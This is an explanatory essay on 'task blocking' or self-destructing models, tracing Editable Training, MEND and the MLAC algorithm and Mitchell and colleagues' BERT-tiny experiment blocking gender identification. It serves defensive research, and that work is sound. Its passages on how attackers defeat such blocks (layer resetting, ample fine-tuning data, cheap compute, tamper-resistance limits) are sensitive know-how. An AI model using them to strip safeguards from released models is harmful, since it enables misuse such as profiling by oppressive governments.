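Sinitsin and colleagues tested Editable Training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by giving test images random new labels and editing the model to predict them. With ordinary training, an edit changed the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. Editable Training reduced this to 1.42 points, and the error rate before editing was almost the same, at 6.34% instead of 6.3%. They attributed this small difference to spare capacity in the network. A defender also needs spare capacity for a second goal, blocking a task, which may take more of it than correcting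 one answer.

This is very close to MAML, which the paper cites, because the outer loop backpropagates through the editing steps to improve θ. However, each inner loop learns from a single example, and L_edit measures the result on that same example, whereas MAML would use new ones. Unlike MAML, the method also learns the step size and includes the model's performance before the update in its objective. A defender could keep L_base for the desired task and reverse the aim of the term measured after the update.

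*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) moved further from MAML. Its method, MEND, trains small separate networks to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better edit. The training loss still depends on how the model behaves after the edit, but the outer loop updates only the editor networks, not the model's initialisation, so it needs no second derivatives. Eric Mitchell, Chelsea Finn and Christopher Manning worked on both this paper and the one on self-destructing models.

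The paper calls MEND's approach extrinsic, because the ability to edit lies outside the model, and Editable Training's intrinsic. Only the intrinsic kind suits a defender, since an attacker can ignore any separate network that comes with the weights. However, it also needs more memory. The team that used MEND to edit a model with 11 billion parameters did not have enough memory to run Editable Training on models with 2.7 billion or more. BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, was far below that limit.

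## What it means to block a task

Task blocking means training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task is about as hard as starting from random weights, while the model still does its desired task well. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 and called the result a self-destructing model.

### The attacker and the random baseline

The attacker has the released parameters θ, a set Dₙ of n labelled examples of the harmful task, and a set F of adaptation procedures. Each procedure f fully specifies how to fine-tune the model. One might train every layer for 500 steps at a low learning rate, and another might freeze the lower layers and train the rest for 100 steps. The attacker tries the procedures and keeps the model that scores best, so a larger F roughly represents an attacker with more resources. Mitchell and colleagues included ordinary fine-tuning and a search over its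 settings, and left more advanced methods to future work.

They compare the result with a random baseline, a network with the same architecture but random parameters θᵣ. It gets the same examples and the same search. Anyone can generate random weights, so a released model that does no better than this baseline gives the attacker no advantage.

Real attackers may do better, however, by using a similar model that another developer has published without a block. Blocking a task in one model therefore only denies them whatever advantage that model would have had over those already available.

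### Cost in data

Data costs matter when the attacker has few labelled examples and would find it expensive to collect more. For a given number of examples n, the advantage of the released model is

E_data(n) = max over f in F of M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max over f in F of M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

where M is a score for which higher is better, such as accuracy on held-out examples. The overall measure is the average of this difference over several values of n. A positive result means that the released weights help the attacker, and a successful block brings it to zero or below.

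The formula above has a maximum where the workshop version prints a minimum. A minimum would describe an attacker who keeps the worst result, but the paper's surrounding text describes one who looks for the best.

The accuracies below are invented to show how the measure works. The harmful task has two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Examples | Random weights | Ordinary model | Censored model | Blocked model |
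|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| 100 | 60% | 78% | 76% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| Average advantage | – | 14 points | 13 points | 0 points |

An attacker who fine-tunes the ordinary model on ten examples gets further than one who trains from random weights on 100. The censored model is almost as useful to the attacker, even if no classifier could read the attribute from it before fine-tuning. With the blocked model, the attacker needs 1,000 examples to reach 75%, which the ordinary model passes with 100 examples.

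The individual differences matter as well as the average, because the average can hide a partial failure. A model that scored 62%, 60% and 64% in the three rows would also have an average advantage of zero, but it would give an attacker with only ten examples a ten-point advantage.

### Cost in compute

If data is cheap, an attacker may be able to learn the task even from random weights, and the main benefit of a pretrained model is that it gets there sooner. The second measure fixes a target score p and compares the computation needed to reach it:

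E_compute(p) = C(F, θᵣ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C measures the resources needed to search through the procedures in F until one reaches p. Suppose a model with random weights needs 2,000 training steps to reach 80% accuracy and an ordinary pretrained model needs 300. Pretraining saves 1,700 steps, and a block should reduce that saving to zero.

Mitchell and colleagues allowed for several measures of an attacker's effort, including arithmetic operations, training steps, settings tried and elapsed time. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether blocking made the attack harder. Suppose the random baseline reaches the target in 2,000 steps at the first learning rate tried, while a blocked model reaches it in 200 steps but only at the last of 40 learning rates. The blocked model takes 1,800 fewer steps than the baseline if only the successful run counts, but 6,000 more if the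 whole search counts, because 40 runs of 200 steps add up to 8,000.

The Stanford group tested only the data measure and left the compute measure to future work. Later researchers have concentrated on compute. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat resistance as slowing down fine-tuning. They prove that, for a broad class of such defences, an attacker who knows enough can restore the speed with modest effort. There is still no agreed way to measure how much effort an attack takes, and *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their metrics.

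### Hard cases for the definition

Some tasks are so easy to learn that pretraining hardly helps. In the biographies that Mitchell and colleagues used, a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. A pretrained model could beat that by less than ten points, and blocking could not have made the task hard. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pretraining would help more.

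When an attacker has enough data, a model trained from random weights can learn many tasks about as well as a pretrained one, so the data measure approaches zero even for a model with no block. A result of zero is evidence of a successful block only if an ordinary model scores well above zero under the same conditions.

The need for compute may not stop such an attacker either. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also say it is unclear how much the need for training data limits attackers.

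An attacker can also overwrite layers with random numbers before fine-tuning. If F includes resetting every layer, the attacker can always reproduce the random baseline, so the advantage cannot fall below zero except by chance. Making the model a worse starting point than random weights therefore gives no extra protection against this attacker. Resetting only some layers could be more effective, because it might remove the block while keeping useful knowledge in the others. An evaluator who measures an advantage of zero has shown this only for the procedures they tried.

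A harmful task may be hardest to block when it is close to a desired one. Suppose most nurses in a dataset are women and most surgeons are men. An accurate prediction of someone's profession is then also evidence of their gender, and an attacker needs only a few examples to learn the connection. Blocking gender identification completely would require making the model worse at identifying professions.

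*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this conflict for linear models. The attacker freezes the feature extractor and trains a new linear head. How fast the head trains depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. In the standard bound, each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the best head by at most 1 − 1/κ. Cutting the squared distance to a tenth therefore takes up to 22 steps when κ is 10 and up to about 2,300 when κ is 1,000.

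Under this definition, an extractor is protected if it makes κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, without making it larger for the desired task. No extractor can achieve this if the inputs for the two tasks vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance.

The formula for the curvature depends on the inputs but not on the labels. When both tasks use the same texts, as profession and gender prediction do in the Stanford experiment, κ is the same for both no matter which extractor is used. A block would have to work in some other way, such as by removing features that help predict gender but not profession.

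### What "self-destructing" means

In the article for Stanford HAI, Henderson describes a self-destructing model as one that is extremely difficult to repurpose and gives an attacker little benefit over starting from scratch. Despite the name, the model contains no hidden program that erases its weights, and it still performs its desired task. If an attempt at harmful fine-tuning fails, the attacker keeps the original download and can try again with different settings.

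Mitchell and colleagues suggested that future work might hide triggers in a network's architecture, which would be closer to literal self-destruction. Some later researchers have designed models to collapse under harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) uses the term "immunization" instead, partly because a defender may want the model to keep working after someone has tried to misuse it.

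The same paper distinguishes two levels of resistance. Under strong resistance, the model never becomes more harmful than a chosen threshold, however long the attacker trains it. Under weak resistance, crossing the threshold takes more training than the attacker's budget allows. Task blocking aims for weak resistance, since even a model with random weights can learn a task with enough data and computation. Casper and colleagues apply this limit to open-weight models in general. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make misuse "sufficiently onerous".

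How much it helps to make a harmful task harder to learn depends on the attacker. Needing 1,000 labelled biographies instead of 100 might discourage someone working alone, but it would hardly hinder a government with a population register. An oppressive government is one of the Stanford group's main examples of an attacker.

### Who chooses the harmful task

A developer can only block a task after identifying it and finding data that represents it. Mitchell and colleagues defend this premise by comparing it to red teaming, in which defenders act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. A developer would look for likely misuses, block those, and rely on access controls and other measures for the rest. This is a reasonable defence of a tool for known harms, but the tool offers no protection against misuses nobody anticipated.

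The workshop paper deliberately does not define which uses are harmful and leaves that decision to the model's creator. The mathematics works equally well for any task, so a company could use it to block a competitor's product or an unwelcome form of research. Even a well-meant block on identifying gender would hinder someone who might need to do so in old applications to check whether a hiring system treats women fairly. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that a definition of harm may protect some groups at the expense of others.

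The harmful examples a developer collects to block a task could help an attacker if they leaked. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives fraud as a case where data is hard to find and risky to create. It recommends keeping such datasets private or using harmless tasks that imitate dangerous ones. But a defence is harder for outsiders to check when its data is private, and one that works on an imitation may not work on the real task.

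A block could also make a developer overconfident. After blocking one task, the developer might publish a model that it would otherwise have kept private. If the block failed, or people misused the model in some other way, the defence would have increased the harm.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests discourages it from using an ability but leaves the ability intact, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. That is why ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in the experiment Henderson described. Task blocking aims to stop an attacker from adding or recovering an ability. It does not by itself make a model refuse anything, but a developer could combine it with refusal training.

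Unlearning is closer to task blocking, but it has a different standard of success. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, such as one person's records, and should produce a model like one retrained without them. Unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour, and should produce a model like one retrained without any examples of it.

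In both cases the reference model has still learned from all the remaining data, which may make the removed ability easy to learn again. Task blocking compares the model with an untrained one that has random weights. This is a stricter standard for the harmful task, and it can be used for any task, even when it is hard to identify which training data to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, because these come from many different examples and there may be no clear set to remove. Gender identification has a similar problem, since information about gender appears throughout ordinary text.

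An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why models have to be compared after fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost the same outputs, including on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it significantly faster than the oracle. A network with random initial weights, trained to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

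In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that removing all information about a task, by a standard statistical measure, does not guarantee slow recovery. They define recovery time as the time the fastest attack in a given family takes, much as the Stanford definition uses the best result in F.

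## The MLAC algorithm step by step

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC) algorithm for task blocking. It keeps MAML's two loops, but the inner loop simulates an attack and the outer loop changes the starting weights to make that attack fail.

### From MAML's objective to MLAC's

MAML with K inner steps chooses an initialisation θ to minimise

Σ Lᵢ(θ_K)

where θ_K stands for the weights after K steps of fine-tuning on task i. MLAC splits the model into a feature extractor θ and a head w_d for the desired task. The simulated attacker has its own head, w_h, and a learning rate, α_h. After k steps of the attack, the extractor has become θₖ and the attacker's head has become wₖ. The objective is

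min over θ and w_d, max over w_h and α_h, of: L_d(w_d, θ) − (1/K) Σ L_h(wₖ, θₖ)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. L_d is the loss on the desired task and L_h is the loss on the harmful one.

| | MAML | MLAC |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for the loss after fine-tuning | As low as possible | As high as possible |
| Tasks in the inner loop | Many, drawn at random | One known harmful task |
| Loss before fine-tuning | Not in the objective | As low as possible on the desired task |
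| Inner steps that count | The last | All K, equally |
| Head and learning rate for the inner loop | The head is part of θ, and the learning rate is usually fixed | Both learn to help the attacker |
| Weights at the start of training | Random | Pretrained |

The minus sign reverses MAML's aim. With the negated term alone, the outer loop could wreck the network, leaving it as useless to the attacker as random weights. The desired-task term prevents this, much as the base loss does in Editable Training, but it covers only the predictions of the model as released. The objective does not keep the model easy to fine-tune for other harmless tasks, or even for the desired one, and Mitchell and colleagues left that goal to future work.

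### One round of training

The program starts with the pretrained extractor, the two heads, a learning rate for the attacker, and labelled data for both tasks. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a fine-tuning procedure from a set F̃, which stands in for the set F of procedures that a real attacker might try.
2. Draw one batch of examples of the desired task, K batches of the harmful task for the inner loop, and one more harmful batch for testing.
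3. Copy the extractor and the attacker's head, and fine-tune both for K steps on the K harmful batches. Keep the weights from every step.
4. Measure the harmful loss after each step on the test batch. Call these losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K.
5. Measure the desired loss, ℓ_d, using the original extractor and the head w_d.
6. Update the extractor: θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_d − (1/K) Σ ℓₖ).
7. Update the attacker's head and learning rate in the direction that lowers (1/K) Σ ℓₖ.
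8. Update the desired-task head in the direction that lowers ℓ_d.

The program then discards the fine-tuned copies and begins the next round from the new θ. In practice, the set F̃ contained only ordinary fine-tuning with nearly optimal settings, such as K steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

With K = 0 and no calibration (an adjustment to the attacker's predictions), MLAC becomes adversarial censoring. The harmful term in the formula must change to the loss before fine-tuning, because an average over zero steps is undefined. The attacker then trains only a head on the current extractor.

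Mitchell and colleagues also used Adam for the outer updates in steps 6 to 8. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and step 6 combines the desired and harmful losses into one gradient, so the two losses share those averages. Separate averages may work better. *DETER* (2026) compared the two approaches for suppressing medical knowledge during a language model's pretraining. Shared averages made the suppression look stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all the extra loss on medical text disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Separate averages did far less damage to closely related knowledge, and the models were at least about as hard to fine-tune. These comparisons used a single fine-tuning run for each setting. Such a short-lived effect is less likely to count as protection in MLAC, which measures the harmful loss during an attack, though only for K steps.

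### Why the simulated attacker learns

A weak simulated attack makes any model look well protected. Suppose the harmful loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the model starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 0.5. One gradient step lowers the loss to 0.49 with a learning rate of 0.01, to 0.245 with a rate of 0.3, and to zero with a rate of 1. A developer who simulated only the first attack would see almost no progress and could conclude that the model was safe.

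Step 7 guards against this by improving the attack during training. It applies MAML with its original sign to the attacker's head and learning rate, looking for values that give a low harmful loss after K steps. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* had already mentioned learning the rate as an option. Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018), in *How to train your MAML*, pointed out that a fixed rate requires a compute-intensive search for each new dataset. A defender has a further reason to learn the rate, because each change to θ can change which rate works best against it, so the result of a search at the start of training would soon be out of date.

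The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one in that it starts with a head the outer loop has prepared for this extractor, while a real attacker would normally start with a random head. But the simulated attacker is weaker in that it has only K steps and never tries anything outside F̃.

The contest can also become unbalanced, as in adversarial censoring. If the attacker's head and learning rate improve too slowly, the extractor may learn to resist only weak attacks.

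### Passing gradients through the attack

Steps 6 and 7 both need to know how the average harmful loss depends on where the attack began. The program finds out by working backwards through the simulated attack. Write uₖ for everything the attacker has changed after k steps, meaning the extractor and the head together. With plain gradient descent, each step is

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − α_h∇Aₖ(uₖ)

where Aₖ is the loss on the inner-loop batch for that step. Let B be the loss on the test batch, and let gₖ be the gradient of the average harmful loss with respect to uₖ, including its effects on all later steps. The calculation starts at the end:

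g_K = (1/K)∇B(u_K)

gₖ = (1/K)∇B(uₖ) + (I − α_hHₖ)gₖ₊₁, for k = K − 1 down to 1

g₀ = (I − α_hH₀)g₁

Hₖ is the Hessian of Aₖ at uₖ. The matrices in brackets are the same as in MAML's outer gradient. The first term in the second line is new and comes from measuring the loss after every step, not only after the last.

The same backward pass gives the gradient for the attacker's learning rate:

−Σ ∇Aₖ(uₖ)·gₖ₊₁, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

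If the inner steps point in directions that lower the later test losses, this sum is negative and step 7 raises the learning rate. If the steps overshoot, the sum is positive and step 7 lowers the rate.

One pass provides gradients for the extractor, the attacker's head and the learning rate. MLAC updates the extractor to increase the harmful loss, and the head and learning rate to reduce it. This resembles the gradient reversal layer in adversarial censoring, except that a whole simulated attack lies between the extractor's starting weights and the loss.

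Antoniou and colleagues had introduced losses after every inner step to make MAML more stable. When only the last loss counts, its gradient passes back through every inner step, and repeated multiplication can make it explode or vanish. Two of their three runs with one version of MAML became erratic, while all three with their improved method, which included this change among several others, were stable. They weighted the steps equally at first and gradually shifted the weight towards the last one, because otherwise the final loss could end up higher than with ordinary MAML.

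MLAC keeps the weights equal throughout, which can favour the wrong model. Suppose that in a 16-step attack the harmful loss on one model stays at 0.69 for 12 steps and then falls to 0.10 for the last four, for an average of 0.54. Another model has a loss of 0.50 at every step. The average favours the first model, even though the attacker ends up with a much better classifier from it.

Standard machine learning software makes the backward pass awkward. A model normally stores its parameters internally, and an optimizer overwrites them at each step to save memory, which destroys the history that the outer loop needs. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) introduced *higher*, a library that solves both problems for the machine learning framework PyTorch. It converts an existing model into a function that takes its parameters as an input, and replaces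 the optimizer with a version that keeps each set of weights and records how it produced the next. It supports most of PyTorch's standard optimizers, including Adam, which is useful for simulating attacks because a real attacker is likely to use Adam too. Using Adam makes the equations longer, since each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one.

Mitchell and colleagues built MLAC with this library. The program has to keep the weights, gradients and internal activations from every inner step until the backward pass is over. At four bytes per parameter, 16 copies of BERT-tiny's weights take up about 280 megabytes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 16 copies of the weights alone would take up about 450 gigabytes.

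### Calibration

Maximising the loss can produce a poor defence when there are only two labels. Imagine a classifier that always gives 95% probability to the label it chooses, and chooses wrongly for 95 biographies out of 100. Its average cross-entropy is 2.85, about four times the 0.69 that a classifier gets by giving each label 50%. But an attacker who swaps the two labels has a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with a loss of 0.20. The classifier that gives each label 50% would be less useful to the attacker.

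Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, had encountered this problem when training image encoders to hide one kind of scene, such as an army base, while keeping another recognisable. They observed that a classifier that is confidently wrong still separates the two classes, so it can recover by reversing its outputs. They changed the encoder's loss to push each prediction towards the opposite of the classifier's current one, which lowers the classifier's confidence whether it is right or wrong.

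MLAC strengthens the attacker instead. After each inner step, the program applies the best linear correction it can find to the attacker's scores, and only then measures the harmful loss. Let zᵢ be the pair of scores that the fine-tuned copy gives to biography i, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The correction is a 2 × 2 matrix W that solves

maximise Σ log softmax(Wzᵢ)[yᵢ], with every entry of W between −1 and 1

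where [yᵢ] picks out the probability of the correct label and the sum covers the test batch. In the example above, the classifier's scores are 1.47 for the label it chooses and −1.47 for the other. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps them, and the loss falls from 2.85 to 0.20. No other W does better, because the classifier's 95% confidence now matches its accuracy. The extractor therefore gains nothing by flipping the labels.

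The attacker's head could learn the same swap, but it receives only one outer update per round, while the correction is available immediately. In the experiment, calibration improved blocking modestly on average.

Calibration also limits how much the outer loop can gain by raising the harmful loss. Setting W to all zeros gives both labels a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. The best W cannot do worse than that on the same batch, so the harmful term cannot exceed 0.69. Without calibration, cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the outer loop could keep lowering the objective by making the attacker's mistakes more confident.

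However, because W's entries are limited, W cannot fully correct scores that are too close together. If the two scores are equal and opposite, W can at most double the difference between them. A classifier with scores of 0.01 and −0.01 that is right 95% of the time would still have a loss of about 0.68 after the best correction, almost the same as the loss from guessing. The learned head makes this problem less likely, because further training can enlarge the scores.

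Finding W is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver will not get stuck at a poor solution. But W depends on the model's weights through the scores, and the outer gradient has to account for this. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) provided software that can do this by differentiating the conditions that any solution must satisfy, which avoids backpropagating through each step of the solver. The dependence makes little difference here because W is already optimal for the batch on which MLAC measures the loss, so a very small change in W hardly affects that loss.

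### A convex example

A constructed model with a single parameter shows what MLAC's objective can achieve when the harmful loss is a simple bowl. The two losses are

L_d(θ) = ½θ²  and  L_h(θ) = ½(θ − 1)²

so the best value is 0 for the desired task and 1 for the harmful one. The simulated attack takes one step with a fixed learning rate of 0.3. This multiplies the distance to 1 by 0.7, and the harmful loss afterwards is 0.245(θ − 1)². The objective is therefore

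½θ² − 0.245(θ − 1)²

Its slope, θ − 0.49(θ − 1), is zero at θ ≈ −0.96. The outer loop has moved the model away from the harmful optimum and past the desired one.

The defence raises the harmful loss after one attack step from 0.245 to 0.94, but it also raises the desired loss from 0 to 0.46. An attacker who continues for 16 steps still reduces the harmful loss to about 0.00002. The defence nearly doubles the attacker's starting distance from the harmful optimum, and two extra steps more than make up for that.

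A developer could give the harmful term more weight:

| Weight on the harmful term | Starting point | Desired loss | Harmful loss after 1 step | Extra steps the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | – |
| 1 | −0.96 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −2.77 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 4 |
| 2 | −49 | 1,200 | 612 | 11 |

A weight of 2 ruins the model for its desired task, and the attacker still needs only 11 more steps. Above about 2.04 (1/0.49), the objective has no minimum because the harmful term curves downwards more strongly than the desired term curves upwards, so the outer loop pushes θ away without limit. For a two-label classifier, calibration prevents this by capping the harmful term.

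Simulating the attacker more realistically weakens the defence here. If the attacker can learn its learning rate, the rate converges to 1, which solves the harmful task in one step from any starting point. Moving θ away from 0 then gains nothing. If the rate stays at 0.3 but the objective averages over 16 steps, the best starting θ is −0.06, hardly different from no defence. In both cases, θ stays near 0 because moving it gives almost no protection.

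The same limit applies to any strongly convex loss, which is one whose curvature never falls below some positive value. In the standard bound that Zheng and colleagues use, the squared distance to the optimum after t steps is at most

(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (starting distance)²

where κ is the loss's condition number. The starting point appears only in the last factor. Each further step shrinks the bound by a constant proportion, so a defender has to multiply the distance again and again to add a few steps each time.

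The bound also contains κ, which a defender who controls the feature extractor can change. Zheng and colleagues train the extractor with one penalty that raises κ for the harmful task and another that lowers it for the desired task, without simulating an attack. But an attacker who updates the extractor as well as the head changes the curvature during training, so the guarantee no longer applies.

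### Local optima and saddle points

If a defender can change only the starting point, lasting resistance requires a harmful loss with places where gradient descent gets stuck. Neural networks can have such places, including local optima, where the loss is above its minimum but every small change increases it, and saddle points, such as the point in the two-weight model where both weights are zero.

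Suppose the harmful loss in the one-parameter model has two valleys:

L_h(θ) = ¼(θ² − 1)² − 0.2θ + 0.21

The deeper valley is at θ = 1.09, with a loss of 0.001, and the shallower one is at θ = −0.88, with a loss of 0.40. A ridge at θ = −0.21 separates them. The desired loss is still ½θ², and the attacker's learning rate is still 0.3.

| Starting point | Desired loss | Harmful loss after 16 steps | Harmful loss after 100 steps |
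|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| −0.126 (MLAC, K = 1) | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| −0.208 (MLAC, K = 16) | 0.022 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| −0.25 (chosen by hand) | 0.031 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last row shows a result that was impossible in the convex problem. Moving the starting point by a quarter of a unit raises the desired-task loss only slightly, yet ordinary gradient descent never gets the harmful loss below 0.40, no matter how many steps it takes.

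MLAC's objective is not minimized at that point. With one inner step, its minimum nearest the original model is at −0.126, from which the attacker easily reaches the deeper valley. With 16 steps, the minimum is almost on top of the ridge. The slope there is so slight that 16 steps of fine-tuning barely move the model, and the harmful loss stays at 0.48, which scores better on the objective than the 0.40 in the shallow valley. But the point is just on the side of the ridge that slopes toward the deeper valley, so the attack succeeds after about 35 steps.

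A long delay and a permanent trap therefore look the same in a short inner loop. Only an attack much longer than the simulated ones can show which one a trained network contains. In the BERT-tiny experiment, the attacker could take up to 1,000 steps, far more than the inner loop used.

Mitchell and colleagues explain MLAC in similar terms. The 2023 version of their paper includes a simplified drawing of the two losses with two possible starting points. From the first, gradient descent easily reaches the best solution for either task. From the second, it still reaches the best solution for the desired task but is likely to get stuck in a local optimum for the harmful one. MLAC is supposed to move the model from the first kind of point to the second. The drawing illustrates a hypothesis about how the method works and is not based on measurements of a trained network. If MLAC blocked every attack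 in a test, that would be consistent with the hypothesis, but MLAC might also have only slowed harmful fine-tuning for longer than the attacks lasted.

They also acknowledge that an attacker could escape such a trap by resetting parts of the network, or in the extreme case most of it, and then recover the best harmful solution. In the two-valley example, replacing θ with a random number between −1 and 1 would put it on the attacker's side of the ridge about 60% of the time, and the attacker could try again after a failure. They respond that resetting a real network throws away some of the expensive pretraining, which raises the cost of the attack.

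The trap is hard to remove only if it involves most of the layers. MLAC's inner loop simulated only ordinary fine-tuning, so its objective did not favor such a trap over one that an attacker could remove by resetting a layer or two.

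## The gender identification experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on a single pair of tasks. They trained BERT-tiny to identify people's professions from short online biographies while making the model hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. They then ran thousands of fine-tuning attacks on the resulting model and several comparison models.

### The biographies

The biographies come from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in automated hiring. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name and a phrase such as "is a nurse". This gave them 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Half of the biographies are no longer than 72 tokens. The first sentence states the occupation, so a classifier has to predict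 it from the rest of the text.

People usually write these biographies in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's gender from the pronouns. The labels are therefore only male or female, and the researchers acknowledge that this simplification leaves some people out.

The pronouns also let even a network with random weights exceed 90% accuracy on the original text after ten examples, so Mitchell and colleagues replaced them with "they" and "their".

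Biographies edited this way still contain plenty of information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues had gone further, deleting first names and titles such as "Mrs" as well as pronouns. They then selected equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue to gender. Classifiers trained on 42,000 of these biographies still identified gender correctly 65.5% or 68.2% of the time, depending on their type. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest clues.

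Researchers had mostly used this pair of tasks to study how to remove bias. Mitchell and colleagues used it as a first demonstration, but they also saw practical reasons to block a model from detecting demographic traits. Their example is a country that wants to automatically identify people of a particular religion or sexual orientation.

### Training and attacks

MLAC ran for 50,000 rounds on the training set. The version with 16 simulated fine-tuning steps per round therefore went through 800,000 steps of simulated attack.

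The real attacks used 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies from the validation set, which MLAC had not trained on. For each attack, an automated search tried 50 fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, batch sizes, step limits (up to 1,000) and choices of which layers to freeze. The search method, called a tree-structured Parzen estimator, uses the scores of earlier runs to pick promising settings for later ones. Mitchell and colleagues repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and biographies, for a total of 1,200 fine-tuning runs per model.

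They compared five models, all with the BERT-tiny architecture:

| Model | Preparation before the attack | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | What an attacker can do without the released model |
| BERT | Ordinary pretraining | The advantage that a defence has to remove |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | Pretraining, then training on professions | Whether learning the desired task is enough to block gender |
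| Adversarial censoring | Pretraining, then training on professions with gender censored | Whether a defence needs to simulate fine-tuning |
| MLAC | Pretraining, then MLAC | The proposed defence |

To avoid underestimating the attacker, Mitchell and colleagues gave it one unrealistic advantage. They measured the accuracy of each of the 50 runs on the entire evaluation set and took the best score as the result. A real attacker with 20 labelled biographies would have to choose among the runs using some of those 20.

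Ideal tuning raises the attacker's accuracy, but a block's success depends on the difference between the released model and the random baseline, which is also ideally tuned. If random weights are more sensitive to the learning rate than pretrained ones, ideal tuning could raise the baseline more, making the blocked model look better protected than it would against an attacker who tunes on a few examples. The experiment did not include a search with realistic tuning, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

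The six repeats measure how much the results vary between attackers, but not how much they would vary if the developer trained the defence again. The example commands that Mitchell and colleagues published with their code run all six attack seeds against the same trained model. Adversarial training can be unstable, so training with MLAC again using a different seed might have produced a stronger or weaker defence.

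### Results

Mitchell and colleagues plot their results but don't tabulate them. The accuracies after fine-tuning range from roughly 55% to 80%. The bottom of that range is barely better than always guessing the more common gender, which was right 53.5% of the time in the version of the data that Ravfogel and colleagues used. The top is well above the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues reached with far more training data, but the two figures are not directly comparable. De-Arteaga and colleagues had balanced the occupations and removed names and titles, while Mitchell and colleagues mention changing only the pronouns.

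With MLAC, the attacker's accuracy was nearly identical to the random baseline's at all four dataset sizes, so downloading the blocked model gave the attacker almost no advantage. The baseline also learns from the biographies, so matching it does not mean the attacker was just guessing.

Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect on the attacker's accuracy. The censored model was also trained on professions, so this result helps rule out the simpler explanation that MLAC succeeded because learning the desired task made the network forget whatever had been useful for identifying gender.

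In a separate comparison, Mitchell and colleagues trained versions with 0, 4 and 16 simulated inner-loop steps and concluded that this depth was vital. Sixteen steps were enough to bring the attacker's performance close to the random baseline, even though the attacker could train for more than 60 times as long.

Calibration, the correction that stops the defence from simply flipping the labels, improved blocking modestly on average across versions with different inner-loop depths. This average does not show how much calibration added to the 16-step version, which was already close to the baseline and had little room to improve.

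The blocked model also remained good at identifying professions. Even the version with the strongest block did better than an ordinary BERT-tiny that had learned the task from a few examples, and its results varied little between repeats.

### Does simulating fine-tuning explain the block?

The depth comparison is the best evidence for the method's central idea. Adversarial censoring failed, but adding simulated fine-tuning to otherwise similar training produced a block. The dataset, model size and training on professions are unlikely to explain the difference, since all the versions shared them.

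The versions differed in how much data they processed. Over 50,000 rounds, MLAC uses 850,000 batches of gender-labelled biographies at a depth of 16 and 50,000 at a depth of zero, which is adversarial censoring. Running adversarial censoring for 17 times as many rounds would have shown whether the extra data mattered. The extra data was probably not the main cause, because 50,000 rounds of censoring had no visible effect.

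In the constructed example with two valleys, a 16-step simulation led to a starting point that resisted attack for only about 35 steps. A 1,000-step attack would have overcome such a short delay, so the block in BERT-tiny was probably more durable.

But these attackers had very little data. With batches of 20 biographies, 1,000 steps go through a set of 200 a hundred times. A network often memorises its examples long before that, and further steps do little to improve its accuracy on new ones. The attacks may therefore have stopped improving because they had too little data. An attack with many more examples would be a better test of whether the block lasts.

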